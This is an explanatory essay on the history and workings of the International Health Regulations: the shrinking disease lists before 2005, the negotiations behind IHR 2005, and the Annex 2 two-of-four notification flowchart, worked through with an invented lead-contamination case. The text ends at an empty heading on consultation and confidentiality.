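# The IHR Annex 2 decision instrument: from disease lists to all-hazards notification, and what it suggests for AI

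## What states had to report before 2005

The International Health Regulations (IHR) are the binding international rules on the spread of disease across borders. They require governments to report certain outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for health, and they limit the trade and travel restrictions that other governments may impose in response. The World Health Assembly, WHO's main policy-making body, adopted the present version (IHR 2005) in May 2005, and its reporting duties began in June 2007. The previous version, IHR 1969, in its final form required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Governments had no duty to report an unknown virus, a chemical leak or contaminated food.

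The IHR bind every WHO member state that does not reject them, whereas most treaties bind a state only once it has agreed to them, usually by ratification. *From International Sanitary Conventions to Global Health Security* (Fidler, 2005) explains that WHO's constitution lets the Assembly adopt regulations against the international spread of disease on these terms. A state may also accept the regulations with reservations, as Cuba, India and Surinam did according to WHO's *International Health Regulations* (1971), the treaty-series text of IHR 1969.

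The opt-out rule addressed the problem that few states had joined all of the many health treaties negotiated since the 1890s. In 1947 the US State Department complained that some countries on the main sea and air routes had accepted only obsolete conventions, or none. WHO's first regulations, in 1951, replaced twelve of these agreements.

A State Party is a state bound by the IHR. WHO's *International Health Regulations* web page lists 196 of them, two more than WHO has members, and the latest amended text, in force since September 2025, applies to 182. A notification is a state's official report to WHO of an event on its own territory. IHR 2005 introduced two more terms. The National Focal Point is the office in each state that communicates with WHO at all hours. A public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) is a formal status that WHO's Director-General may give to an extraordinary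 event that endangers other states through the spread of disease and may call for a coordinated response. States must notify WHO of events that *may* come to qualify as a PHEIC, and the Director-General decides later whether one does.

### From six diseases to three

Cholera spread across Europe between 1830 and 1847, and each country responded with its own quarantine rules. These differing rules delayed ships and cost merchants money. In 1851, European governments met in Paris for the first International Sanitary Conference. At the conferences that followed, states agreed to tell each other about outbreaks of specified diseases and, in return, to limit their restrictions on travellers and goods to what science and public health required. Fidler calls this arrangement the "classical regime" and finds that its substance hardly changed until 2005.

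The choice of diseases reflected European concerns. The conference of 1851 discussed cholera, plague and yellow fever, which Europeans regarded as threats from elsewhere. Governments added no disease long common in Europe to the main convention until 1926, when they added typhus and smallpox. A longer list was possible, since the Pan American Sanitary Code of 1924, a regional treaty, also covered influenza, polio and typhoid.

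Accounts of how the list later shrank sometimes disagree on the dates, so the dates here come from the legal texts. The International Sanitary Regulations of 1951 covered cholera, plague, yellow fever, smallpox, typhus and relapsing fever. In July 1969 the Assembly adopted a revised text, renamed the International Health Regulations, which removed typhus and relapsing fever from the "diseases subject to the Regulations". The amendments of May 1973 removed no diseases. WHO's *Additional Regulations amending the International Health Regulations (1969)* (1974) show that they changed the measures against cholera, the vaccination certificates and the definition of an airport, and gave states three months to object. In May 1981 the Assembly removed smallpox, which vaccination campaigns had eradicated. WHO's *Additional Regulations amending the International Health Regulations (1969)* (1982) give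 1 January 1982 as the date the deletion took effect. From then until 2007 the list contained only cholera, plague and yellow fever, the same three diseases that the delegates had discussed in 1851.

### What a list does well

Under IHR 1969, a national health administration had to notify WHO by telegram or telex within twenty-four hours of learning of the first case of a listed disease on its territory. It then had another twenty-four hours to define the infected area. The same notification deadline applied to cases that arrived from abroad, including those on board a ship or aircraft. A reasonably certain clinical diagnosis was enough, and laboratory confirmation could follow. Governments also had to report immediately if they found the yellow fever virus in mosquitoes or the plague bacillus anywhere in their territory, even without a human case.

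After the first telegram, a government had to send counts of cases and deaths at least once a week during an epidemic. It also had to send weekly figures for every town next to a port or airport. Once an outbreak had ended, it had to confirm each week that no new cases had appeared, and keep doing so until the area counted as free of infection. WHO passed all this on to the other health administrations and, under Article 11, also told them which weekly returns had not arrived.

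Rules like these are easy to apply. The official on duty only has to know whether the patient has cholera, not judge how grave the outbreak is or how far it might spread, so two officials in different countries with the same laboratory result should reach the same answer. Breaches are also easy to see, because a government that confirms a case and sends no telegram within a day has broken the rule. Under IHR 1969, a government could not defend its silence by arguing that the event was not serious, as it always can under a vaguer duty to report "serious" events.

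The advantage of clear rules was smaller in practice than on paper, because somebody outside the government had to know about a case before they could identify a violation. IHR 1969 confined WHO to information that governments themselves supplied (Baker and Fidler 2006, *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*). WHO needed the government's consent to investigate an outbreak on the spot, and it had no power to punish violations. As early as 1969, P. Dorolle wrote in WHO's own *Chronicle* that the regulations were "very often a dead letter" on both notification and trade measures. Fidler cites this assessment along with similar complaints from the 1970s.

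### Diseases outside the list

The more obvious defect was that the list left out new diseases. *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases* (Cash and Narasimhan, 2000) reports that thirty or more had emerged over the previous two decades. None of them was added to the list. Ebola, a haemorrhagic fever that can kill a large share of those it infects, was never on it, so a government with an Ebola outbreak had no duty under the IHR to notify WHO.

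HIV is the most informative case because experts considered adding it to the list and decided against it. Fidler gives three reasons. Few people thought listing HIV would do much against the epidemic. States were already ignoring their duties for the listed diseases, so a longer list looked pointless. And public health officials had come to prefer human rights law as their legal instrument, because coercion and discrimination were driving infected people away from prevention programmes. Meanwhile, several governments began to demand AIDS-free certificates from travellers. WHO objected that IHR 1969 allowed no health documents beyond those it named. Governments generally ignored this argument, and Fidler finds it weak because it would have outlawed even a scientifically justified certificate for any new disease.

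The Assembly could have kept the list up to date through the opt-out procedure, which existed so that rules could change without a new treaty each time. But it used the procedure on the list only to remove diseases. Claude-Henri Vignes, WHO's legal counsel, wrote in 1989 that binding regulations could not keep pace with the health needs of the moment. The deletion of smallpox supports his point. Although the disease no longer existed, the change took effect more than seven months after the Assembly's vote.

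Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new viral disease, appeared in southern China in November 2002. According to *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags*, a study of delays in outbreak reporting, the Chinese health ministry reported 300 cases to WHO on 11 February 2003 and later acknowledged that the outbreak had begun 87 days earlier, on 16 November. SARS infected more than 8,000 people in 29 countries within eight months and cost the world economy an estimated US$30 billion to US$100 billion. Because SARS was not a listed disease, the 87-day delay did not breach any notification duty under IHR 1969. Even if the Assembly had voted to add SARS on the day the first patient fell ill, the amendment would, at the pace of 1981, have taken effect around the end of the epidemic.

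Before SARS appeared, WHO's *Global Crises* (2002), a paper setting out the case for revised regulations, warned that any list of diseases might be obsolete "the day after it was printed". It added that a list also covers too much, since a case of a listed disease is not always a danger to other countries. The danger depends on the size of the outbreak, how fast it is spreading, how the disease passes from person to person and whether there is a border or an airport nearby. The duty to notify under IHR 1969 took no account of these factors, so a state had to report a case of plague in a remote district just as it would one in a port.

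### The price of reporting

The second defect was that a government that reported cholera or plague could expect other governments to close their markets and borders to it, even if the regulations didn't allow it. WHO also automatically published notified cases in its *Weekly Epidemiological Record*, and a government had no way to consult WHO in confidence while it worked out how serious the outbreak was.

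Peru lost more than US$770 million in trade in 1991 after an outbreak of cholera, and its tourist industry lost an estimated US$150 million. In late January its health ministry received reports of a rise in stomach illness in Chancay, on the coast north of Lima, and a field team identified cholera. By 9 February hospitals had admitted 1,859 people and 66 had died. Cash and Narasimhan report that Bolivia, Chile and Ecuador banned perishable food from Peru, while Argentina banned its fish and called off a football match. Within two weeks of the start of the outbreak the European Community was boycotting all Peruvian fish, one of the country's main exports, and it then extended the ban to all imports from Peru. The medical grounds for these bans were weak. WHO and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stated that April that no cholera outbreak had ever been traced to food imported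 across a border.

India's experience in 1994 was worse. On 20 September a hospital in Surat admitted seven patients with what looked like pneumonia, and two died within a day. Officials declared plague at once rather than wait a week for laboratory results. As many as 500,000 people fled the area. India notified WHO, as the regulations required, and screened departing travellers. WHO asked other states not to impose restrictions, but countries across Asia and the Eastern Mediterranean stopped flights, several Gulf states and Bangladesh stopped importing Indian food, and Italy embargoed all Indian goods. Most of the estimates that Cash and Narasimhan found put the losses above US$2 billion, while WHO gives US$1.7 billion.

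Even the extent of the plague is uncertain. Official figures showed 876 cases and 52 deaths, but these were based on broad clinical signs because the affected area lacked working laboratories. A WHO team found evidence of a limited outbreak in Surat, while a later Indian report concluded that no case met WHO's bacteriological standard. This weakens the claim that a list of named diseases spares officials any judgement, because a list does so only where somebody can make the diagnosis. Many of the countries with most to report could not do that quickly.

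In the same year the United States had 14 confirmed plague cases and two deaths. Cash and Narasimhan observe that Peru and Viet Nam confirmed more cases than India in 1993 and 1994 but faced no restrictions. The severity of the disease evidently did not determine how other countries responded. Cash and Narasimhan blame alarming press and television coverage, which fits the sequence of events during India's outbreak, when Bangladesh halted traffic at the border before anyone had confirmed a case.

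Peru and India both reported their outbreaks, but their losses show why a government might hide one. The evidence for concealment is weaker because hidden outbreaks leave few records. It consists mostly of testimony from officials and specialists, though that testimony is consistent over several decades. Fidler describes routine violations of the duty to notify, and Baker and Fidler name fear of the political and economic consequences as a cause.

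Later field research supports this and suggests that the motive outlived IHR 1969. *Epidemiology of Cholera in the Philippines*, from 2015, reports that fear of trade and travel sanctions still deterred accurate cholera reporting there and elsewhere in Asia. In *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, from 2026, a field epidemiologist recalls a municipality that did not want to declare a cholera outbreak because it depended on tourism. Both accounts concern a disease that officials knew well and that had been on every international list since the nineteenth century.

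The two defects therefore needed different remedies, and fixing the first could make the second worse. The Assembly ordered a revision of the regulations in 1995, and early proposals would have extended reporting to any disease of urgent international importance. Cash and Narasimhan welcomed the wider scope but warned that more reportable diseases would give other countries more occasions to impose bans. Governments that already had reason to conceal cholera would then have the same reason to conceal many other diseases.

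## How the negotiators replaced the disease list

On 12 May 1995 the World Health Assembly asked WHO's Director-General to prepare a revision of the IHR, citing the return of infectious diseases and the growth of air travel. The Assembly adopted the revision ten years later. In the meantime WHO tried one replacement for the disease list, dropped it, designed a second, and finally put a short list back because many governments wanted one.

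### Reporting symptoms instead of diagnoses

The first replacement was syndromic reporting, in which a government would report a syndrome, a group of symptoms that occur together, such as sudden fever with bleeding, without waiting to learn which microbe had caused it. Experts convened by WHO chose this approach in December 1995, hoping, as WHO later put it, to capture all important disease events. It suited countries with few laboratories, since a doctor can recognise jaundice without a laboratory test. It could also detect a new disease before anyone had named it.

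The provisional draft regulations that WHO sent to governments in January 1998 replaced the listed diseases with syndromes. Fidler quotes the five named syndromes: acute haemorrhagic fever, acute respiratory syndrome, acute diarrhoeal syndrome, acute jaundice syndrome and acute neurological syndrome. A sixth entry covered "other notifiable syndromes", so some accounts count five and others six.

Governments would not have had to report every patient with diarrhoea. As WHO's wording shows, quoted in *Redefining syndromic surveillance* (2011), a review of the method, the duty applied only where an outbreak was "of urgent international public health importance". The 1998 draft gave five criteria for judging this:

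- rapid transmission in the community
- an unexpectedly high death rate among cases
- a newly recognised syndrome
- a high political or media profile
- restrictions on trade and travel

The draft therefore already contained a rough test for events. Its sixth entry covered any other severe illness, so an official would have had to rely on these criteria at least as much as on the syndrome names.

WHO began a field test in October 1997, before governments had seen the draft. Most of its reports give the number of countries as 22, but its 2002 timeline gives 21. The test went badly from the start, as Fidler's account of WHO's progress reports shows. In July 1998 some of the countries were not ready to begin. By January 1999 WHO had received so little information that it reported a recommendation to extend the test to March. The test ended that month. A year later WHO announced that the revision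 was heading towards notification of "all international public health events".

WHO's *Revision of the International Health Regulations* (2001) gives two reasons for moving away from reporting by syndrome. Countries had found syndromes difficult to report, and nobody could link a syndrome to preset rules for controlling its spread. The first reason is hard to assess because the report contains no figures on how many outbreaks the test caught or missed. The method may have been at fault, or the countries may have started too late.

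The second reason would have applied even if the test had gone well. For each listed disease, IHR 1969 set the maximum measures that other countries could apply to travellers and goods. A syndrome covers diseases that spread in different ways, so no single set of limits fits it. Acute jaundice may be a sign of yellow fever, which mosquitoes carry, or of hepatitis A, which people catch from contaminated food and water. Spraying an aircraft against mosquitoes makes sense only for yellow fever. Under syndromic reporting, governments would have had to report more, without the fixed limits that were meant to protect them when they reported.

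WHO still considered syndromic reporting valuable within a country. A health ministry that sees a rise in diarrhoea can send a team to find the cause. A false alarm wastes a few days' work, but if it reaches other governments, the country can lose exports. Later practice supports WHO's judgement. *Redefining syndromic surveillance* cites a survey in which the health departments using syndromic surveillance served 72% of the US population, and describes a Danish system that tracks ambulance dispatches.

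### Four criteria for any event

In its 2001 report, WHO proposed giving governments a "decision tree", a series of questions for deciding whether a health risk was of urgent international importance. WHO wanted the rules to cover only such risks, but also to be sensitive enough to pick up new diseases. These aims conflict, because a test loose enough to catch an unfamiliar disease early will also catch events that turn out to be harmless.

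By then WHO had some experience of working without a list. Since 1997 its alert network had gathered outbreak reports from laboratories, electronic discussion groups and the media, and had investigated 745 of them with the countries concerned. WHO was also looking into whether the network could cover chemical and nuclear risks. Fidler identifies this as the first sign that the revised regulations might extend beyond infectious disease.

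In May 2001 WHO engaged the Swedish Institute for Infectious Disease Control to work out the criteria. An expert meeting in January 2002 turned a long list of candidate criteria into a draft tool. WHO's 2002 paper *Global Crises* lists the tool's four decision points: seriousness, unexpectedness, capacity for international spread, and international restrictions. Each has a counterpart among the 1998 criteria. Only an event's political or media profile disappeared as a separate criterion, though the 2005 draft still included enquiries from foreign officials or international media among the signs that other countries might impose restrictions.

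WHO also tried to reduce the harm that governments could suffer by reporting. Its 2002 proposals would have let a government contact WHO provisionally and in confidence while the facts were still unclear. WHO would then recommend measures that matched the actual danger of each emergency, instead of relying on a fixed maximum for each disease. These recommendations would not bind other governments. The 1998 draft had included a Committee of Arbitration that could give binding rulings on excessive trade and travel measures, but according to Fidler that proposal "quickly died". The duty to report thus became much broader, while governments that reported had to rely mainly on WHO's credibility to protect them from excessive measures.

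The *Work sheet on the International Health Regulations revision proposals* (2003) let officials try the prototype on invented outbreaks. In one exercise, a country that normally has about 120 cholera cases a year has had 75 in the first three months, all in a remote rural area. It exports little, and mostly to countries where cholera is also common. In another, seven people have food poisoning from a kebab stand beside a large hotel, and a group of visiting businessmen ate there the night before flying home. Participants answered the four questions, decided whether to report, and then compared the instrument's result with their own opinion.

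Under the old rules, the government in the cholera exercise would have had to report the first case. WHO planned to drop that requirement. In a 2004 paper for its regional committee in the Americas, it explained that cholera would in future be reportable only if an outbreak was of urgent international importance. Its examples included an outbreak in an area where the disease does not normally occur, a drug-resistant strain, and restrictions by other states.

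### What SARS changed

WHO first hoped to finish the revision by May 1998, but the target slipped to 1999, then to 2000, 2003 and 2004. Fidler calls the SARS epidemic of 2003 the "tipping point" after which the work sped up. The dates largely support this, but WHO's progress report of 24 March 2003, *Revision of the International Health Regulations*, does not mention SARS. By then WHO had built its criteria into a notification instrument, tried the instrument on its own outbreak alerts and begun formal tests with member states. It also expected to submit the new regulations in 2005. The main effect of SARS was therefore probably that governments kept to the 2005 deadline, since SARS had prompted neither the deadline nor the tests.

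It also gave them an example. An unknown agent was causing an unusual illness, travellers had carried it abroad, and restrictions on travel had followed. Before anyone had identified the virus, an official could have answered yes to the questions about unexpectedness, spread and restrictions. In May 2003 the Assembly set up a working group, open to all member states, to complete the text in time for its 2005 meeting.

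### The return of the list

The first complete draft, of January 2004, based notification on the four questions alone and named no diseases. WHO then consulted governments region by region, and 39 of them also sent written comments. WHO's *Summary report of regional consultations* (2004) describes the decision instrument as generally accepted. Many states wanted a list of diseases as well, but disagreed about whether it should be binding or only a guide. One suggestion was for a special committee to recommend the diseases and review them periodically. Other states wanted only minor adjustments to the four questions.

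The summary records these positions but not the reasons for them. Supporters of a list probably valued the clarity of the old rules, which four questions open to interpretation could not match. A list would also spare officials from working through the questions when the answers were obvious. WHO had objected to relying on a list but had never ruled one out, and in 2001 it had suggested that one might serve as a "supplementary guide".

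The September 2004 draft offered a compromise. A single case of smallpox, SARS, or polio in an area that had eradicated it would require notification. The draft separately listed diseases that officials would always have to assess using the four questions. The flowchart, reprinted in WHO's *Review and approval of proposed amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2005), began with a new question: whether the event involved "a notifiable disease".

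In November 2004, more than 500 delegates from over 150 states met in Geneva for the first round of negotiations. Mary Whelan, an Irish diplomat who had known very little about the subject a month earlier, chaired the talks. In *Negotiating the International Health Regulations*, Whelan (2008) recalls that the delegates could not agree on a common text and, at first, could not agree to let her write one. They referred the decision instrument to a group of experts.

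Twenty specialists from all six WHO regions met on 17 and 18 February 2005 under Preben Aavitsland of the Norwegian Institute of Public Health. One of them, Johan Giesecke, came from the Swedish institute that had worked on the criteria. Their report, WHO's *Instrumento de decisión para la evaluación y notificación de eventos* (2005), merged the flowchart and the separate list into a single chart with three starting points. The first is for diseases for which a government must notify WHO of every case. The experts added influenza with pandemic potential to this group, a year after an outbreak of avian influenza in Asia. The second is for diseases that officials must always assess, and the third is for any other event of potential international concern, including events of unknown cause.

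The negotiators put cholera, yellow fever and the pneumonic form of plague, which infects the lungs, on the always-assessed list. The three diseases, once the only ones countries had to notify, therefore no longer required notification automatically.

The experts justified the always-notifiable list by applying the test itself to the four diseases. They reasoned that any case of these diseases is unusual or unexpected and has a serious impact on public health, so it meets two of the four criteria, which is enough to require notification. The final text, *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events*, retains this reasoning in slightly softer words. Governments that wanted a binding list got one, and it did not limit the duty to report other events.

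In the same report, the experts asked states to carry out validation studies every two or three years. They also asked WHO to use evidence from the field to review the instrument, especially the named diseases, at similar intervals. These checks were needed because the drafting papers are strong evidence of what the negotiators wanted and rejected, but they don't show whether two officials assessing the same event would reach the same answer, or whether that answer would be right.

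### Chemical leaks and deliberate releases

The experts had settled the form of the test, but governments still disagreed about which causes of illness it should cover. In the 2004 consultations, governments accepted that the regulations should apply to biological events and to events of unknown origin. Many were less sure about chemical and radiological accidents, which other treaties and bodies, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, already covered. They feared that the regulations might duplicate existing duties or conflict with them.

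WHO replied that a chemical or radioactive release often first appears as illness, sometimes before anyone knows the cause. If the rules covered only diseases already known to be infectious, a government could wait for proof of the cause before reporting, and the early warning would be lost. WHO also argued that existing treaties did not always cover an accident's effects on health. It commissioned a legal study, which found few conflicts between the draft and other treaties, and changed the draft where there were any. Fidler, who reports this finding, was the study's main author, so his account does not independently confirm it. But member states did accept the wider scope, and the negotiators added provisions on cooperation with other organisations.

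Negotiators found it harder to agree on deliberate releases. An article in the drafts required a state with evidence of an intentional biological, chemical or radiological release on its territory to give WHO all relevant public health information, materials and samples. The United States wanted to keep the article. Brazil proposed deleting it, as did Iran on behalf of the states in WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region. Some governments pointed out that a criminal investigation or national security might prevent them from sharing specimens. Others feared that WHO would be drawn into disputes over weapons and lose the political neutrality it needs to get access to outbreaks. Ten South American states argued that the article was unnecessary because the general duty to notify would already cover any deliberate release that endangered other countries.

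A report to the UN Secretary-General in December 2004 made agreement harder. It recommended that WHO's Director-General keep the UN Security Council informed during any suspicious or overwhelming outbreak, and that the Council be ready to compel states to cooperate. Whelan, who was trying to persuade more than 190 countries to accept binding rules voluntarily, found the prospect of Security Council action "problematic". He recalls that UN officials in New York were then contacted and told how sensitive the talks were.

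The second round of talks stopped early on 27 February 2005, when no delegation answered Whelan's question about whether further progress was possible. The negotiators still hadn't agreed on how to treat outbreaks with unnatural causes when the last round began in May. They resolved the issue by removing the disputed wording. Earlier drafts had defined disease in terms of biological, chemical or radiological sources, but the final definition covers illness "irrespective of origin or source". The experts' version of Annex 2 had given a suspected deliberate release as an example of an unexpected event. According to Fidler, the adopted text does not mention intentional release at all.

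Article 7, which replaced the disputed article, requires a state with evidence of an unexpected or unusual event, whatever its origin, to give WHO all relevant public health information if the event may constitute a PHEIC. It drops the explicit demand for materials and samples. Fidler finds it unclear what Article 7 adds to the ordinary duty to notify, since states already assess under Annex 2 whether an event is unusual or unexpected. The South American states had made much the same point about the disputed article.

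The delegates finished negotiating at about five in the morning on 14 May, and the Assembly adopted IHR 2005 on 23 May. That day the United States stated for the record that it understood the regulations to cover chemical, biological and radiological threats, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. Fidler considers this interpretation accurate, although the negotiators avoided stating it explicitly in the text.

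## How the Annex 2 decision instrument works

The phrase the negotiators settled on, "irrespective of origin or source", is part of the definition of disease in Article 1. WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)*, the consolidated text now in force, defines a disease as an illness or medical condition of any origin "that presents or could present significant harm to humans". An event is any appearance of such a disease, or any incident that could lead to one. A national official starts from these definitions because they determine what has to go through the Annex 2 decision instrument.

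They also extend the duty to notify to all hazards. If forty workers collapse in a factory, the official doesn't have to know whether the cause was a microbe, a gas or contaminated food, or whether somebody did it on purpose. An event can also occur before anyone is ill. If a solvent tank leaks into a river above a town, the leak is an event that same day, because people may drink the water. The Government of Canada's *Canada and the International Health Regulations* lists infectious diseases, contaminated food, natural disasters, chemical agents and radiological or nuclear events among the hazards covered. The definition is limited to threats to human health, so it excludes a cattle disease that cannot harm people, even if the disease stops a lot of trade.

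The duty to notify applies only to events on a state's own territory. A state that finds evidence of a risk elsewhere, such as an infected traveller or a contaminated shipment, has a separate duty under Article 9 to inform WHO within 24 hours "as far as practicable".

### The time limits

Annex 1 of the IHR requires every state to be able to assess all reports of urgent events within 48 hours. Article 6 gives the state 24 hours from the assessment to notify WHO through its National Focal Point. WHO's *Notification and other reporting requirements under the IHR (2005)*, a briefing note for governments, presents these as consecutive steps, so a government can take up to three days to notify WHO after a report reaches its national office. IHR 1969 allowed one day, but the official only had to recognise a listed disease.

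Annex 1 defines an urgent event as one that has a serious public health impact, or that is unusual or unexpected and could easily spread. Article 6 has no such limit. It obliges states to assess "events occurring within its territory", which, taken literally, would include a single case of food poisoning. WHO's briefing note takes a middle position, that states must assess the events that may meet at least one of the four criteria.

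The three days do not include the time before the national office hears of the event. Clinics and district offices must pass on what they know "immediately", but Annex 1 sets no deadline in hours for this and does not say when the 48 hours begin. During talks on the latest amendments, Russia and Malaysia proposed moving the 48-hour limit into Article 6 and counting from when the National Focal Point receives the information. India, New Zealand and the United States proposed nearly the same, according to a compilation of proposals from WHO (2023). The Assembly adopted neither version. If local officials were slow to tell the capital, a delay like the 87 days before China reported SARS could therefore, in principle, fall largely outside the time limits.

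### Three routes into the flowchart

Annex 2 consists of a one-page flowchart and a questionnaire that helps officials answer the flowchart's questions. Three boxes at the top of the flowchart sort events by what officials already know about them.

The first box contains the always-notifiable diseases: smallpox, polio, human influenza caused by a new subtype, and SARS. A single case of any of them goes straight to notification, wherever it occurs and however well doctors have contained it. The case must fit WHO's case definition, so this route depends on a diagnosis, as all of IHR 1969 did. Under the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, the focal point gets the health department's approval and notifies WHO within 24 hours of confirmation. If doctors strongly suspect one of these diseases but have no laboratory result yet,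 the focal point may discuss the case with WHO.

Another box lists the always-assessed diseases, which are cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, West Nile fever and viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola, Lassa and Marburg. The list is open-ended because it also includes other diseases "of special national or regional concern", such as dengue, Rift Valley fever and meningococcal disease. Officials must assess every event involving these diseases against the four criteria, but they notify WHO only if the event meets at least two.

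The official has to judge each outbreak of these diseases against the criteria, although some papers wrongly describe the diseases as automatically notifiable. The mistake may come from the wording of the box, which says the diseases are listed because they have shown they can cause serious harm and spread rapidly between countries. This describes the diseases in general, but it can read as if every outbreak already meets two of the criteria. Seventy-five cholera cases in a remote district where cholera is common may meet none of them, even though cholera has spread across borders for two centuries.

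Everything else goes through the middle box, which covers any event of potential international public health concern, including events of unknown cause. Officials assess these events against the same four criteria as a cholera outbreak. They must always assess events involving a disease on the always-assessed list, such as yellow fever. With an unlisted illness, an official first has to decide that the event might concern other countries, and an overworked or nervous official can decide that it doesn't.

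### The guiding questions

The questionnaire has two to four guiding questions under each of the four criteria, eleven in all. Answering yes to any question under a criterion is enough to meet it.

| Criterion | Guiding questions |
|---|---|
| Serious public health impact | 1. Is the number of cases or deaths large for this type of event, given the place, time or population? 2. Could the event have a high impact? 3. Does the country need outside help to detect, investigate or control it? |
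| Unusual or unexpected | 4. Is the event unusual? 5. Is it unexpected from a public health perspective? |
| Risk of international spread | 6. Is there evidence of a link to similar events in other states? 7. Could the agent, its vehicle or its host cross a border? |
| Risk of travel or trade restrictions | 8. Have similar events led to restrictions before? 9. Is the suspected source a food, water or other product that has crossed a border? 10. Did the event occur at an international gathering or in an area of intense tourism? 11. Have foreign officials or international media requested information? |

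Questions 2 to 5 and 7 come with examples. A high impact is more likely if health workers are among the sick, treatment is failing, the population is short of food or vaccines, or the area is densely populated. An event is unusual if nobody knows the agent or the route of transmission, or if the illness is more severe than expected. It is unexpected if the country had eliminated the disease or had never reported it.

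The answers to several questions depend on where the event happens. Ten cases of yellow fever may be a normal month in one country and unheard of in another, so an official needs to know what is normal before answering questions 1 and 4. Many countries lack the records to establish this. Question 3 partly makes up for the gap, because it lists too few laboratories and surveillance too weak to find new cases in time as examples of needing outside help. The same outbreak can therefore count as serious in a poor country but not in a rich one. This is reasonable for an early warning system, because a country that cannot control an outbreak is more likely to export it.

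The questions on restrictions are about how other countries behave, and the answers may have little to do with medical danger. After what happened to Peru in 1991 and India in 1994, an official could answer yes to question 8 for almost any outbreak of cholera or pneumonic plague. The outbreak would then need to meet only one more criterion to be notifiable. Under question 11, enquiries from foreign journalists count as a sign that restrictions may follow. A government with a modest outbreak and a lot of press attention has good reason to want WHO's assessment on record before its neighbours act, although it may also want to avoid more attention.

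The *Proposed Draft Decision Instrument for Assessment of Public Health Emergencies*, an early draft, was looser on this criterion. Any area with international tourism was enough for a yes, which would have included most capital cities. The adopted text requires "intense" tourism or an international gathering. The draft also asked separately whether the event was a known or suspected release, intentional or accidental, of a chemical, radiological or biological agent. The adopted text dropped this question, but such releases can still meet the other criteria.

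It is not entirely clear how far the questionnaire binds officials. The whole questionnaire appears under a heading that begins with the word "examples", and a note below the heading states that the examples "are not binding". Yet the same pages instruct officials to answer yes to a criterion if they answer yes to any of its questions, and end by saying that states "shall notify" an event that meets any two criteria. The most natural reading is that the four criteria and the two-of-four rule are law, while the detailed circumstances are advice on applying them. On this reading, an official could depart from an example for a good reason, but could not replace the criteria with others.

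WHO also wrote guidance for the officials who use the instrument. According to PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, experts and users from around the world reviewed the guidance at a meeting in Geneva in October 2008. WHO added case scenarios that show how to apply the criteria, and the guidance includes the case definitions for the four always-notifiable diseases. It is meant to make officials' answers more consistent, and researchers have since measured how much those answers still differ.

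### Any two of the four

The four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible combinations of answers. A state must notify WHO if at least two answers are yes, which is the case in 11 combinations (six with two yeses, four with three and one with four). The other five, four with one yes and one with none, don't require notification.

The 16 possible sets of answers are not equally common, so although 11 of them lead to notification, states do not have to notify 11 out of every 16 events. Most illness that a health ministry hears about is ordinary and local, and meets none of the criteria. The count is more useful for comparing rules. If one yes were enough, 15 of the 16 sets would lead to notification, and if three were necessary, only five would. The count also shows when a doubtful answer matters. If an official is sure of three answers and unsure of the fourth, the fourth affects the decision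 only when exactly one of the others is yes, as it is in three of their eight possible combinations.

No single criterion is required. Four of the 11 sets of answers that lead to notification include a no for seriousness, and four include a no for international spread. A state must therefore notify WHO of a serious and unusual outbreak in an isolated valley even if the official sees no significant risk that it will spread beyond the valley. A PHEIC is by definition a risk to other states through the international spread of disease, so the instrument covers more events than could become PHEICs. An early warning should have this breadth, because the official's view of the risk may turn out to be wrong. The Director-General later decides whether an event is a PHEIC. That decision must take the instrument into account, but it also depends on expert advice, scientific evidence and what the state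 has reported.

An official who follows the flowchart may never read the written rule, so the two need to agree. The flowchart has six question boxes: one on seriousness, two on whether the event is unusual, two on spread and one on restrictions. Six is the fewest boxes needed to check for two yeses in this order. An official who answers yes to both of the first two questions must notify. With one yes, the official goes to a box on spread, where another yes means notification and a no leads to the question about restrictions. With two noes, the official goes to the other box on spread. A no there ends the assessment, since one remaining question cannot supply two yeses, while a yes leads to the question about restrictions, which decides whether the official must notify.

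The flowchart therefore covers all six pairs of criteria. The easiest pair to overlook is spread and restrictions, which an official reaches only after deciding that an event is neither serious nor unusual. This pair matters most when an event involves contaminated goods.

### An invented case: lead in a spice

Suppose that on a Monday morning a food laboratory tells the National Focal Point of a spice-growing country that it has found lead in one sample of ground turmeric from a city market. Lead damages children's brains. Nobody is known to be ill, and it is unclear how much of the spice contains lead or where the rest of the batch went.

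The lead in the turmeric is an event because it creates a potential for disease, and it enters the flowchart through the middle box. The official has until Wednesday morning to assess it. A single sample with no patients does not show a serious impact. The finding is not unusual, because the country has found lead in its spices several times before. Without sales records, there is no sign that the turmeric has left the country. Because all three answers are no, the official skips the question about restrictions and reaches a box that reads "Not notified at this stage", with an instruction to reassess when more information becomes available.

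A more cautious colleague could reach the opposite result on the same facts. The examples under question 2 include an event that poses a significant risk even though few or no people have fallen ill, and the spread of toxic material that could contaminate a population. On that reading, the event would be serious. The colleague might add that nobody knows how the lead got into the turmeric, and an unknown source or route is an example of an unusual event. With two yeses, the country would have to notify WHO by Thursday morning. Both officials have read the text correctly but differ on how much to infer from one sample.

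On Thursday the mill's records show that it exported half the batch to two countries. The vehicle of the poison has now crossed a border, so the answer to question 7 is yes and the event meets the international spread criterion. The source is an exported food that may be contaminated, so the answer to question 9 is also yes and the event meets the restrictions criterion. Two criteria are enough to require notification, so the first official's doubts about seriousness no longer affect the result. If the official finishes the reassessment at 4 p.m., the notification is due by 4 p.m. on Friday.

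Both "yes" answers rest on the same fact, that the product was exported. Read literally, the questionnaire would make almost any contaminated export notifiable, even one that could do little harm. An official might object that the criterion requires a *significant* risk of spread, and that a trace of lead in a small shipment does not pose one. The text supports both readings, and WHO receives more false alarms under the literal one.

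On Saturday, blood tests show high lead levels in children near the market. The event is now also serious, but the state has already decided to notify WHO on other grounds, so it sends the new results as an update. Article 6 requires a state to keep sending timely and detailed information after a notification, including laboratory results, the number of cases and any help it needs. If the importing countries find the lead first, Article 9 requires them to report it because the goods are contaminated. IHR 1969 would not have required any of the three governments to report anything to WHO.

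### Consultation and confidentiality

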